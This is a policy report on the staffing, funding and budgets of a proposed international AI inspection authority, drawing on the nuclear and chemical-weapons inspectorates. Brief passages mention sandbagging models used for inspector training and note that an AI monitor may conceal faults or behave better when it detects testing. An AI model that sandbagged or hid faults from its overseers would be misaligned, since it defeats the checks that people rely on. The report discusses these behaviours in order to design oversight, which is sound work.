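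The money might not persuade many governments. Suppose that 190 countries with 8 billion people are in good standing and the project makes $100 billion a year in profit. A country of 50 million people would receive about 0.058 per cent of that profit, or $58 million, a little over a dollar per person. The bargain becomes attractive if profits are many times larger, as they would be if the project built AGI. But governments would be accepting real limits now in exchange for a dividend that may never come.

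Opponents of the bargain reply that most poor states would give up nothing by agreeing not to train above the threshold, because they could not afford the chips to do so. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues used, 10^27 operations in a year would take about 32,000 H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $1 billion in 2025. Market forces are also spreading AI without the bargain. According to Clare and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. A country that expects to get AI anyway will not accept much inspection in exchange for a promise of access.

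This reply is right about training but understates what else the authority needs. Poor countries have votes in the General Assembly, and they can join a boycott of uninspected models or refuse to host a company's hidden data centre. Rich countries without a leading developer, such as the United Arab Emirates, can afford the chips, so they would be giving up a real option to train frontier models. The authority may have to offer them more than it offers the poorest countries, which would make the bargain harder to defend as fair.

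The larger difficulty is that access helps enforcement only if someone can withdraw it. A supplier can cut off a subscription to a model, so a country that subscribes risks losing access if it breaks the rules. A country that has received a training recipe or a copy of the weights can break its promises and keep the technology, as India kept its plutonium. But governments that want technological independence want technology that nobody can withdraw. Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can leave recipients dependent on the states that lead in AI, and that those states may welcome this. After the American order of June 2026, Anthropic's customers abroad learned how complete such dependence can be.

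A treaty could soften the conflict by offering both kinds of access for different models. Countries could use the newest models as a service, under contracts with developers in at least two countries, and only a vote of the authority's members could end a country's access for breaking the rules. Countries could also have the weights of older models that had passed tests for dangerous abilities, and run them on their own machines indefinitely. A developer's home government could still cut off access to the newest models, so a cautious country would run its hospitals and tax offices on the older ones.

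## How the authority gets skilled staff

Most people who know how to draw out a model's capabilities work for developers, at salaries no public body matches. The authority could hire them at special pay rates, borrow experts from governments or companies, contract with outside evaluators, or train its own staff. Borrowing is the quickest and cheapest option, but it helped discredit a UN inspectorate in the 1990s.

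### The skills and who has them

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows the range of staff the work requires. It lists machine-learning researchers, software engineers, chip experts, specialists in protecting weights, and people who run evaluations and attack model protections. It also includes people who understand both AI and a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Lawyers, project managers and paralegals would build the cases and track deadlines.

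The AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its technical jobs between research scientists and research engineers. According to its September 2026 job notice, *Misuse Red Team*, the scientists choose the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while the engineers build the systems that run the experiments. Without good engineers, an evaluator can easily mistake broken test runs for failures by the model.

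Inspection takes a different kind of skill. Tucker (1996), who served as a UN weapons inspector in Iraq, gives an example in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Iraq declared that only ten scientists had worked on its biological weapons programme. The inspectors noticed that the list included senior officials and technicians but no middle managers, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. Someone who knows how a developer staffs a large training run could spot a similar gap in its records.

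Developers are also recruiting weapons experts. Anthropic advertised for a manager with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and OpenAI reportedly sought someone similar for biological and chemical risks. Sofi points out that such people used to work for defence ministries, national laboratories and international bodies. The authority would compete with developers for biologists and chemists as well as programmers.

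### Pay and staff numbers

| Employer | Pay for technical staff | Who can apply | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Often $1 million or more, including shares | Varies | Not comparable |
| AISI | £65,000 to £145,000 before tax | Almost all nationalities, for technical jobs | About 250 in August 2025; more than 100 technical staff by June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed | EU citizens | More than 140 in 2026, with over 40 in the safety unit |
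| A body on the UN scale | Roughly $80,000 after tax for a mid-career specialist, plus a cost-of-living supplement | Citizens of member states | Depends on the body |

The pay figures for developers and the AI Office come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which also reports that a few pay packages at developers reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The AI Office's staff numbers come from a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

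The UN pay scale hinders recruitment less than its reputation suggests. In Vienna or Geneva, the supplement can add half or more to base salary, bringing a mid-career specialist to about $120,000 after tax. That is about what AISI's highest salary leaves after British tax. But the UN sets its scale by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one, so pay does not rise when AI developers bid for the same people.

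AISI addresses this problem with a technical allowance. At its highest level, it adds £70,395 to the ordinary civil service salary of £74,605. AISI also offers early access to models and freedom from product deadlines, which evidently persuades some people to give up most of what a developer would pay. An international body could copy the allowance if its founders wrote it into the staff rules. This would be the best arrangement for independence, because the staff would owe their jobs only to that body. However, diplomats may object to paying engineers more than ambassadors.

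Besides money, slow hiring and nationality rules can be obstacles to recruitment. Transformer reported that the EU AI Office took months to hire people and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. An authority with 190 members would face much stronger pressure over nationality, so it should at least decide who is eligible for technical jobs before advertising them.

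The AI Office's two enforcement units had a total of 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. New recruits would bring the total to about 111 if the budget allows. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the units needed at least 200. The new contracts last one year at first and six years at most, which is a weak offer to someone with a permanent job at an AI developer.

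### Experts lent by governments

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was set up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had no regular budget, so governments lent it nearly all its professional staff and paid their salaries. Governments also lent equipment. An official recalled in a United Nations oral history that France sent protective suits, Britain sent computers, Germany provided helicopter support and the United States sent laboratory equipment.

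This worked well at first. UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months, and many governments sent their best people, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM. Later, governments tended to offer less experienced staff. Inspectors often could not return for follow-up visits, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites that colleagues already knew. Chief inspectors got three days of training and the others got none.

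A country that lends equipment can also learn what inspectors are planning. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, and before each flight UNSCOM had to tell the US government which places it wanted photographed. An AI authority that asked an intelligence service for satellite pictures of a suspected data centre would reveal its suspicions to that service.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, US officials said they had intercepted Iraqi communications while helping UNSCOM and had given it only the parts relevant to weapons. The officials argued that Iraq was to blame, because the institutions that hid the weapons also guarded the regime. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that at least two technicians lent to run UNSCOM's remote cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine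 service. He concluded that reliance on governments had helped destroy UNSCOM.

In its review, the UN commission that succeeded UNSCOM acknowledged a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was compromised and under American influence, but it did not rule on the spying. The inspectors had left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the newspaper reports that followed did not end the inspections. The reports did make it harder to send UNSCOM back, and they gave weight to a complaint Iraq had made for years.

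The Security Council asked a panel how to resume inspections in Iraq, and Amorim (1999) gave its findings in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*. The panel judged that UNSCOM and the nuclear agency had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons programmes, so borrowed experts had done the technical work well. But it wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly where possible, and it wanted inspectors to receive intelligence from governments without giving any back. Under the plan published by the United Nations (2000), the new commission paid its own staff, who could not take instructions from any government. It could accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances, with its chairman's approval.

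Spying would be even easier in AI. A reliable way around a model's protections might fit in one email, so a lent engineer would not have to steal the weights. Employing staff directly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an intelligence service can recruit the authority's own employees, and staff who expect to return to a government job have a reason to please that government. The authority could still use lent experts for training and standards, where they would see few secrets. For tests of unreleased models, it should employ the staff itself and mix nationalities in each team. The Iraq inspectors found that mixed teams made it harder to accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

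### Staff from developers and outside evaluators

Developers could lend engineers who know the newest models, including their undocumented faults. But an engineer on loan would have an interest in their employer doing well and its rivals doing badly, and might learn the rivals' secrets. It would be safer for a developer's staff to explain its systems and help inspectors run them, while the authority's own staff choose and score the tests. AISI already has to manage close contact with developers. Its misuse team, which attacks developers' protections, tells applicants they may work with teams from Anthropic and OpenAI.

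Contracts with METR, Apollo Research or similar groups would bring in experienced evaluators within weeks. But these groups need developers' goodwill to continue their other work. If one of them does all the authority's testing, the authority may be unable to tell whether the results are sound. It needs enough staff of its own to design the contract, repeat some tests and publish findings that the contractor would rather soften.

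The second Iraq commission trained specialists from more than 50 countries, kept them on a roster, and hired them for short periods when it needed them. This filled some gaps, but few people had made biological or chemical weapons in bulk, and they came from very few countries. People who have trained a frontier model are similarly concentrated. A roster would suit biologists and university researchers better than engineers whose main employer is under inspection.

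### Training inspectors on known material

The International Atomic Energy Agency has long relied on Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons lab, to train its inspectors. The lab says it began teaching nuclear measurement in 1973 and has since trained more than 1,000 of them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that all new inspectors have had to take a two-week course there since 1980, though elsewhere the lab says "nearly every". *Analysis of historical delta values for IAEA/LANL NDA training courses* describes how inspectors measure plutonium and uranium samples whose composition the teachers already know, then carry out a practice inventory.

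The AI equivalent of a known sample is a model with a deliberate fault, like the password-locked models in the sandbagging experiment. Teachers could give one to new inspectors and compare their findings with the truth. Such exercises would also measure how often inspectors report a fault in a model that has none, which inspectors could not learn from real inspections alone.

Nuclear inspectors train at an American laboratory without becoming American employees, and they keep the skills when they leave. The host still has some influence because it designs the instruments and can decide whom to admit to the course. An AI authority could limit that influence by teaching on its own machines with models whose weights are public, so that an export order would not stop the training. AISI staff could teach the first courses and then hand them over to the authority.

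Training staff helps the authority only if they stay. A company that wants good evaluators could let the authority train them for a year and then hire them away at several times the salary. The authority could ask staff to commit to two or three years in return for training, but it should expect to train more people than it keeps.

### What the seven-year limit cost

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits most professional staff to seven years. The limit prevents lifetime careers there and opens posts to more countries. In a stable workforce, it also means that at least one in seven of these staff leaves each year, including those the organisation would most like to keep.

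Member states have made exceptions to the limit on length of service since 2014, when they let the director-general rehire former inspectors. The OPCW (2019) called rehiring important for keeping the necessary expertise among its inspectors. A later OPCW decision (2023) acknowledged that the limit might prevent the secretariat from doing its job as well as possible. The director-general could then extend up to ten people's service by one year at a time, for three years at most.

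A wider plan to rehire former staff failed that year because some delegations feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). The OPCW (2025) then allowed rehiring for up to 20 posts at a time, normally after a three-year break, with a review in 2027. In these decisions, the member states never estimated how much experience was being lost, but they kept reopening the tenure rule, which suggests that it was causing problems.

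An AI authority has less reason to copy the seven-year limit. Few of its engineers are likely to stay that long when developers pay so much more. Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date quickly, but experience of how a company answers awkward questions stays useful for longer. The authority could rotate staff between developers every two or three years, which would prevent them from getting too close to any one developer without forcing experienced people to leave.

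### How much of the testing AI could do

AI systems already do some of this work. AISI's misuse team builds software that attacks model protections automatically, including language models that try one approach after another. METR had a model read most of the records from the Hugging Face attack. Reading the 70,000 messages alone would have taken people about 1,170 hours at one minute each, but METR's team had roughly 144 working hours at OpenAI.

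If the authority relies on a model from a company it is inspecting, the company could withdraw access, and the authority's questions could leak. The model may also miss faults it shares with the model under test, or conceal them. Using another developer's model reduces bias, but the two models may have learned from similar data and miss the same faults. A model with public weights, run on the authority's own cluster, is harder to withdraw and keeps the questions private, but it may be less capable than the model it is checking.

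The authority can measure how often an AI model misses misconduct when it reads records. Suppose staff hide 60 records of known misconduct among the real ones and the model finds them all. If the model missed 5 per cent or more of such records, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 60. The test gives little evidence about misconduct that looks different from the planted examples, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of the records that the model marked as harmless.

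Automation would reduce the number of people needed to run tests and search records. It would do less to replace the people who decide what counts as cheating, question a company's staff, or defend a finding before governments. An authority could therefore plan for a smaller staff, but it should not assume that software will make up for the senior people it fails to hire.

### Shares, waiting periods and the way back

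Most experienced recruits will come from AI developers, and many will own shares in their former employer. Suppose a new inspector holds $2 million in shares, and a bad finding would delay one of the company's models and cut the share price by 10 per cent. The inspector would lose $200,000, about a year's pay at AISI's highest level. Keeping the inspector away from that company's models wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a bad finding about a rival could raise the value of the shares.

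The simplest rule is to bar technical staff from owning shares in any developer. Selling shares in an unlisted company can take time and may require the company's permission, so the authority could let recruits start with training or work on standards while they sell. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, would not help if the trustee could not sell the shares either, because the recruit would still know what the trust held.

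Waiting periods are harder to get right. Barring staff from inspecting a former employer for a year or two causes few problems, unless most of them come from the same company. Barring them from joining a developer after they leave would be a much greater burden. An inspector who had tested every major developer's models would have almost nowhere to work afterward, and someone who could earn $1 million elsewhere may refuse the job on those terms.

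The authority could pay departing inspectors their salary for six months while they stay out of the industry, which would be long enough for much of what they knew about unreleased models to go out of date. For a further year they could work for a developer, but not on its dealings with the authority. Inspectors should also have to report job talks with any developer as soon as they begin, and stop working on that developer's models the same day. Otherwise an inspector could negotiate a salary with a company while deciding whether its model was safe to release.

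## What the authority would cost and what governments pay

An authority would cost about $10 million a year if it only set standards, about $100 million if it tested models, and about $300 million if it verified limits on training. Any large rich country could pay these sums alone, but getting many governments to pay their shares on time is harder. In June 2026 the nuclear inspectorate had enough money to last until mid-August, and in November the chemical weapons inspectorate announced that it would pause its operations.

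### What comparable bodies spend

The cost per post in this table is a body's yearly budget divided by its number of staff, so it covers travel, equipment, buildings and meetings as well as pay. Costs are converted at $1.10 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound. Figures marked "about" are rounded.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), all work | €442.1 million | About 2,500 | $195,000 |
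| IAEA, nuclear verification only | €171.4 million | About 800 | $236,000 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | €82.9 million | About 500 | $182,000 |
| Preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty | About $130 million | About 300 | $433,000 |
| International Seabed Authority | About $13 million | About 50 | $260,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £66 million | About 250 | $343,000 |
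| EU AI Office | No separate total | More than 140 | Unknown |

The 2026 nuclear budgets come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The OPCW (2025) approved its 2026 budget at its annual conference. The figure of 800 inspectors comes from The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), but 800 is closer to the size of the whole safeguards department, which includes analysts and technicians who rarely visit a site.

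The nuclear, chemical and test-ban bodies all use the UN pay scale, so their costs differ mostly because of equipment. The test-ban commission runs more than 300 sensor stations and laboratories around the world. An AI authority that monitored data centres remotely might have similar costs. AISI is expensive because of its special pay rates and computing.

The IAEA's cost per post is also too low, because the regular budget leaves out gifts from governments that pay for some of its staff and projects. Its total revenue in 2024 was €724.1 million, or about $319,000 for each of the same 2,500 people, although part of that money goes to development projects that an AI authority would not have.

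### Three illustrative budgets

| Authority | Assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standards secretariat, 40 staff | Same cost per post as the Seabed Authority, which also spends much of its time preparing meetings | 40 × $260,000 = **$10.4 million** |
| Evaluation body, 250 staff | Same cost per post as AISI, plus $9 million for rising test prices and $5 million for meetings and translation | $85.8 million + $9 million + $5 million = **$99.8 million** |
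| Verification agency, 1,000 staff | 700 people at the cost of nuclear verification and 300 at AISI's cost, plus the same two additions and $20 million for sensors and seals | $165.2 million + $102.9 million + $34 million = **$302.1 million** |

The $9 million is what the programme of tests described earlier would cost in its third year if prices tripled annually. AISI's budget already covers some testing, so a little of this is counted twice. The $5 million is a guess. The $20 million is close to what the nuclear agency spends on equipment each year (€18.8 million). It is added to the equipment already included in the cost per post because nobody yet makes some of the devices that AI inspectors would need.

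The verification budget is the least certain. It would be $182 million at the chemical inspectorate's cost per post and $433 million at the test-ban commission's. None of the three budgets includes the initial purchase of buildings and computers.

Salaries could raise the evaluation budget more than any of these assumptions. If the authority had to pay 100 specialists $1 million each to match what developers pay, instead of AISI's top technical salary of about $189,000, it would need another $81 million a year. That would nearly double the cost of the evaluation body, and governments are unlikely to agree to it.

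The nuclear agency has also promised its former employees health insurance that will cost an estimated €409 million, nearly a full year's regular budget, and has set nothing aside for it. In 2013, its external auditor first recommended a plan for funding it. A new authority could avoid such a shortfall by paying into a fund from the day it hires its first employee.

Governments also tend to freeze these budgets. Since the 1980s a group of large Western contributors has pressed UN bodies for "zero real growth", which lets a budget rise only with inflation, and later for "zero nominal growth", which allows no rise at all, according to The Korea Times. The IAEA asked for a 3.8 per cent inflation adjustment in both 2026 and 2027, but its members refused, which cut €51 million from the proposed budgets over the two years. The G77 (2026), the main negotiating group of developing countries, complained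 in February that the second year's freeze amounted to another 3.8 per cent cut.

If prices rose by 3.8 per cent a year, after ten years an evaluation body with a frozen budget of $100 million could buy only what $69 million buys today. The part of its budget spent on tests would lose value even faster.

### How governments divide the bill

Most international bodies get their basic income from assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of the budget. Many set these shares using a version of the UN's scale, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The scale starts from each country's share of world income and lowers it for countries that are poor or heavily in debt. No country pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent. The ceiling benefits only the United States, whose share of world income is above 22 per cent.

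Under the United Nations scale of assessments for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent, China 20 per cent, Japan 6.9 per cent and Germany 5.7 per cent. If a verification agency with a budget of $300 million used the same scale, the United States would pay $66 million, China $60 million and Germany about $17 million. The poorest small states would pay $3,000 each.

UN members receive their bills around the beginning of the year and have 30 days to pay. The chemical inspectorate's members set themselves the same deadline. Many governments miss it. The American financial year starts in October, and for decades the United States has paid most of its UN dues in the last months of the calendar year. UN bodies have therefore had to wait for the money even when the United States meant to pay in full.

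The penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two years, but the Assembly can let it keep voting if it is unable to pay for reasons beyond its control. The nuclear and chemical bodies have similar rules. Under such a rule, a country assessed at $66 million a year could owe almost $132 million and keep its vote, and it could stay that far behind indefinitely by paying just enough each year.

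International bodies draw on a working capital fund while they wait for late payments, and members replenish it when they pay. These funds are small. The OPCW aims to keep between €8 million and €9 million in its fund, about five weeks of spending. The nuclear agency considers its fund inadequate and has asked its members for a larger one.

The chemical inspectorate also cannot spend a payment for 2023 that arrives after the year has ended, because by then it has cancelled the work. Its accounting rules count the payment as part of a "cash surplus", although the inspectorate was short of money all year, and the surplus goes back to the member states by default. In November 2025 the members made an exception and let it spend a €3.4 million surplus from 2023, mostly on security and its mission in Syria. An AI authority should have a standing rule that late payments go into its reserve.

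### If the two largest payers withhold or stay out

If the verification agency had all the UN's members, and the United States and China both withheld their contributions for a year, it would lose 42 per cent of its income, or $126 million. It would normally spend $25 million a month, so the remaining $174 million would last until late July if everyone else paid in January. Pay and benefits take 74 per cent of the nuclear agency's operating budget. At the same proportion, the AI agency's payroll would be $222 million, which the remaining $174 million would not cover even if the agency stopped all inspection travel.

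If neither country joins, the others, whose shares add up to 58 per cent, have to cover the whole budget, so each share rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.7. Germany's bill goes from $17 million to $29 million. That is unwelcome but manageable, and finance ministries can plan for it. Withholding does more immediate damage because the authority has already hired people and signed contracts when the money fails to arrive.

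Other countries would probably not pay for a verification agency that could inspect so little of the world's frontier training. An evaluation body would make more sense for them, and Germany's share of its $100 million budget would be just under $10 million. Each member would have to pay more if fewer countries joined. If the members together accounted for only 20 per cent of the UN scale, each would pay five times its UN share.

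The two largest payers would also be the two countries with the most to inspect. The nuclear agency has less of this problem because it mostly inspects countries other than its largest payers. Under an AI treaty, a government tired of inspections could pay late and wait for the inspectors to run out of travel money, without refusing them entry or breaking the treaty's access rules. Fees on the companies would weaken this pressure, though a home government might be able to block those too.

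### The UN's cash crisis

UN members owed the organization $1.586 billion on 1 December 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. That was 46 per cent of the $3.45 billion regular budget the General Assembly approved for 2026. The new budget was $270 million smaller than the previous year's and abolished about 2,900 posts, almost a fifth of the total.

In May 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the UN was close to bankruptcy because of late payments by the United States and China. By 29 June only 117 of 193 members had paid in full, Vedomosti reported. That count is a poor guide to the amount of money paid, because contributions vary widely. Algeria, the 117th, paid $2.7 million, and the American contribution is more than 250 times as large.

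In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, about half of them part of the UN. The country left the World Health Organization (WHO) the same month with about $260 million unpaid. After a withdrawal, the remaining members at least know what they will have to cover, but the WHO had already cut programmes and staff while it waited for the money.

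Even if Congress approves money for the authority, the authority may not receive it. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel funds that Congress had already approved for international organisations. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, calculated that this could leave enough for about a third of the dues owed to 46 organisations. The administration could pay each organisation a third of its dues, or pay a few in full and the rest nothing.

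It seems to have preferred the second approach. Its spending plan that year covered everything still owed to the nuclear agency ($33.3 million) and the chemical inspectorate ($20.7 million), but none of the $269.6 million still owed to the UN's regular budget. This suggested that a technical body with a security purpose and its own budget would be safer than an office inside the UN, but the events of 2026 make that much less certain.

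### What late payment did to inspections

The IAEA had already nearly run out of cash in 2023, and described that year's payment delays as more acute than ever before. Payments improved in 2024, but members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions after the end of 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* called the increase unprecedented, although it considered the agency's overall finances stable.

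By June 2026 the IAEA had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid that year's contributions, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The agency had already made savings, including on staff benefits. The crisis was still going on when its members met in September. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the agency's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times. In a normal year, its staff carry out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field.

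By November, the chemical inspectorate was missing a quarter of its annual budget, or about €21 million, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the largest contributor had not paid in full and that operations would pause in December. The organisation had already used up its €8 million reserve, according to *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel).

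The United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million by October, according to the weapons expert Gregory Koblentz. If it paid nothing more before the November meeting, it owed about €13.6 million of the missing money, or nearly two-thirds, and other members owed the rest. An American payment would have eased the crisis but not ended the widespread late payment that helped cause it. A year earlier, 32 countries had been in arrears.

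The pause threatened urgent work. Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, inspectors and the Syrian authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons and have been preparing to destroy them. Dallafior warned that the organisation might suspend its activities from 1 January 2027, according to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*. A suspension would also affect its investigations in Ukraine and leave it unable to respond to a new case. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) argued that the halt in American funding was putting critical work at risk.

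Even before the crisis, the organisation had planned fewer visits to chemical plants. Its regular budget had fallen from €85.1 million in 2024 (OPCW, 2024) to €82.9 million. It planned 210 industrial inspections for 2026, down from an annual 241 before the pandemic. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) welcomed the frozen budget but urged the organisation to return to 241 inspections in 2027. Many governments take both positions. The 2027 budget, drawn up before the money ran out, provided for 241 inspections.

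Interrupting AI inspections would do more damage than interrupting most chemical ones, because a developer could finish training a model and release it within three months. The authority should therefore decide in advance which work to protect. It would give priority to continuous monitoring and preserving records, and could postpone conferences and translated reports.

### Gifts, pledges, endowments and reserves

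| Source | How predictable it is | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Governments know the amount years ahead, but the date of payment is uncertain | The largest payers, who can do most harm by paying late |
| Voluntary contributions | A donor can stop in any year | Donors, who choose which work to pay for |
| Multi-year pledges | Fairly predictable for three to five years, unless a new government breaks them | The largest donors, especially before each new round |
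| Endowment | Very predictable once someone has provided the capital | The founding donors, through the terms they set |
| Reserve fund | Certain, but only for a fixed number of months | The authority's director, who can wait for a late payer |

Voluntary contributions let donors decide what an organisation does. The nuclear agency's budget for 2026 lists €159 million of operational work that it can do only if donors pay for it. Its programme against nuclear theft and sabotage gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43 million from donors, so about 85 per cent of the planned work depends on them. Safeguards are better protected, because donors would pay for only about a fifth of the planned operating work in nuclear verification.

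Germany and Spain responded quickly to the chemical inspectorate's shortfall in November 2026, but their gifts equalled only about 8 per cent of it. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, both for specific purposes such as Syria and training, according to El Balad. Because of these restrictions, the organisation could have had money to train foreign chemists but not to send out its own inspectors.

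Multi-year pledges let an organisation plan further ahead, but most parliaments approve spending one year at a time. In 2024 the United States pledged at least $1.58 billion over five years to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and in 2025 a new administration ended the funding. A pledge is safer if the donor deposits the money up front, but few finance ministries will agree to that.

An endowment protects an authority from annual politics but requires a lot of capital. If the authority could spend 4 per cent of the capital a year without running it down, the standards secretariat would need an endowment of $260 million, the evaluation body $2.5 billion and the verification agency $7.5 billion. The secretariat's endowment is realistic. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that pays for public datasets and open software, began in 2025 with $400 million.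 At 4 per cent, an endowment of that size would produce $16 million a year, more than the secretariat needs. But if AI companies or their founders provided the capital, the authority would owe its existence to the people it was supposed to oversee.

Other funds offer some guidance on how to limit a donor's power. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) compares nine international funds for health, climate and development. It recommends that no contributor have more than 20 per cent of the votes, that donors renew their funding every three to five years, and that a fund keep enough cash for 12 months of planned spending. It describes these principles as hypotheses because nobody has tested them on AI. Its evidence also comes from funds that give money to poorer countries, and an inspectorate would face different opponents.

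The authority's main problem would be that the United States could influence it by stopping payment, and a limit on votes would not change that. In an assembly where each of 190 countries has one vote, the United States would have about half a per cent of the votes but still provide 22 per cent of the money. A large reserve would do more to reduce its influence because inspectors could keep working during a dispute.

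The 12-month reserve that Velasco and colleagues recommend would cost the verification agency $300 million. A smaller reserve of $126 million would be enough to replace both the American and the Chinese contributions for a year. Members could build it up over five years by paying an extra 8.4 per cent annually. Some would object to leaving so much money idle, and a large reserve also makes late payment less harmful and so more tempting. The International Telecommunication Union charges interest on late contributions, and an AI authority could do the same and add the interest to the reserve.

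The hope of future income can also distort decisions. The Seabed Authority's founders expected mining revenue to fund it. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, points out that member states have been contributing for 30 years and would save money if mining began, which gives them a financial reason to approve it. U4 does not claim that this incentive caused any particular decision. An AI authority would have the same incentive if its income depended on how many models it approved.

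### The UN's AI panel and its proposed fund

The UN's Scientific Panel on AI is the cheapest kind of international AI body, with part-time experts and a small support staff. Governments asked the Secretary-General to support it mostly with the UN's existing staff and money, which voluntary contributions can supplement. This avoided an argument in 2025 about a new budget, but it means the Panel has to compete with other UN work for a shrinking staff. A staff shortage makes the Panel's report later or thinner, while an inspectorate funded the same way would have to leave some models untested.

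The UN has larger ambitions for spreading AI than for inspecting it. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ideas on voluntary financing to help poorer countries develop AI. According to Velasco and colleagues, his 2025 report proposed a Global Fund for AI, a forum where funders could coordinate, and a system for matching countries with donated goods and services, which could include computing time. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for the fund.

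That would pay for the verification agency for ten years, but the fund is meant to buy computing power, data and training for countries that lack them, and it would depend on donors' goodwill. Governments could link the two by letting the fund pay for national testing institutes in developing countries, whose staff could later work for the authority. Using the fund to pay for the authority's inspections would be riskier, because when donations fell short, the fund's managers would have to choose between a data centre that many members wanted and inspections that some of the largest donors would be glad to avoid.

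## Charging the companies that are overseen

A supervisory fee is a compulsory charge that companies pay for their own supervision. Developers could easily afford one. If together they earned $200 billion a year from AI, a $300 million verification agency would cost them 0.15 per cent of that. But nearly all the money would come from a few companies in one or two countries, and their governments could try to stop them paying.

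### Hassabis's proposal and the brokers' regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose an American body that would test frontier models. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and a lot of compute. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign ones, would have to pass them before being sold in the United States.

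Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join. FINRA raises well over $1 billion a year by charging firms a share of their gross revenue, a fee for each registered employee and branch, and a tiny fee on most share sales. It also charges for exams and filings. Its policy is to spend fines on one-off projects and investor education, so that its staff's salaries don't depend on how many firms it punishes.

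The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules after public comment. A new fee can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, but the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. Firms can also appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC.

The proposal quickly won support from Microsoft's Satya Nadella, among others, and even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, saw merit in it, according to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a version under the SEC. That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

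OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body would write standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. 李 writes that the planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself, and that they expected Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments.

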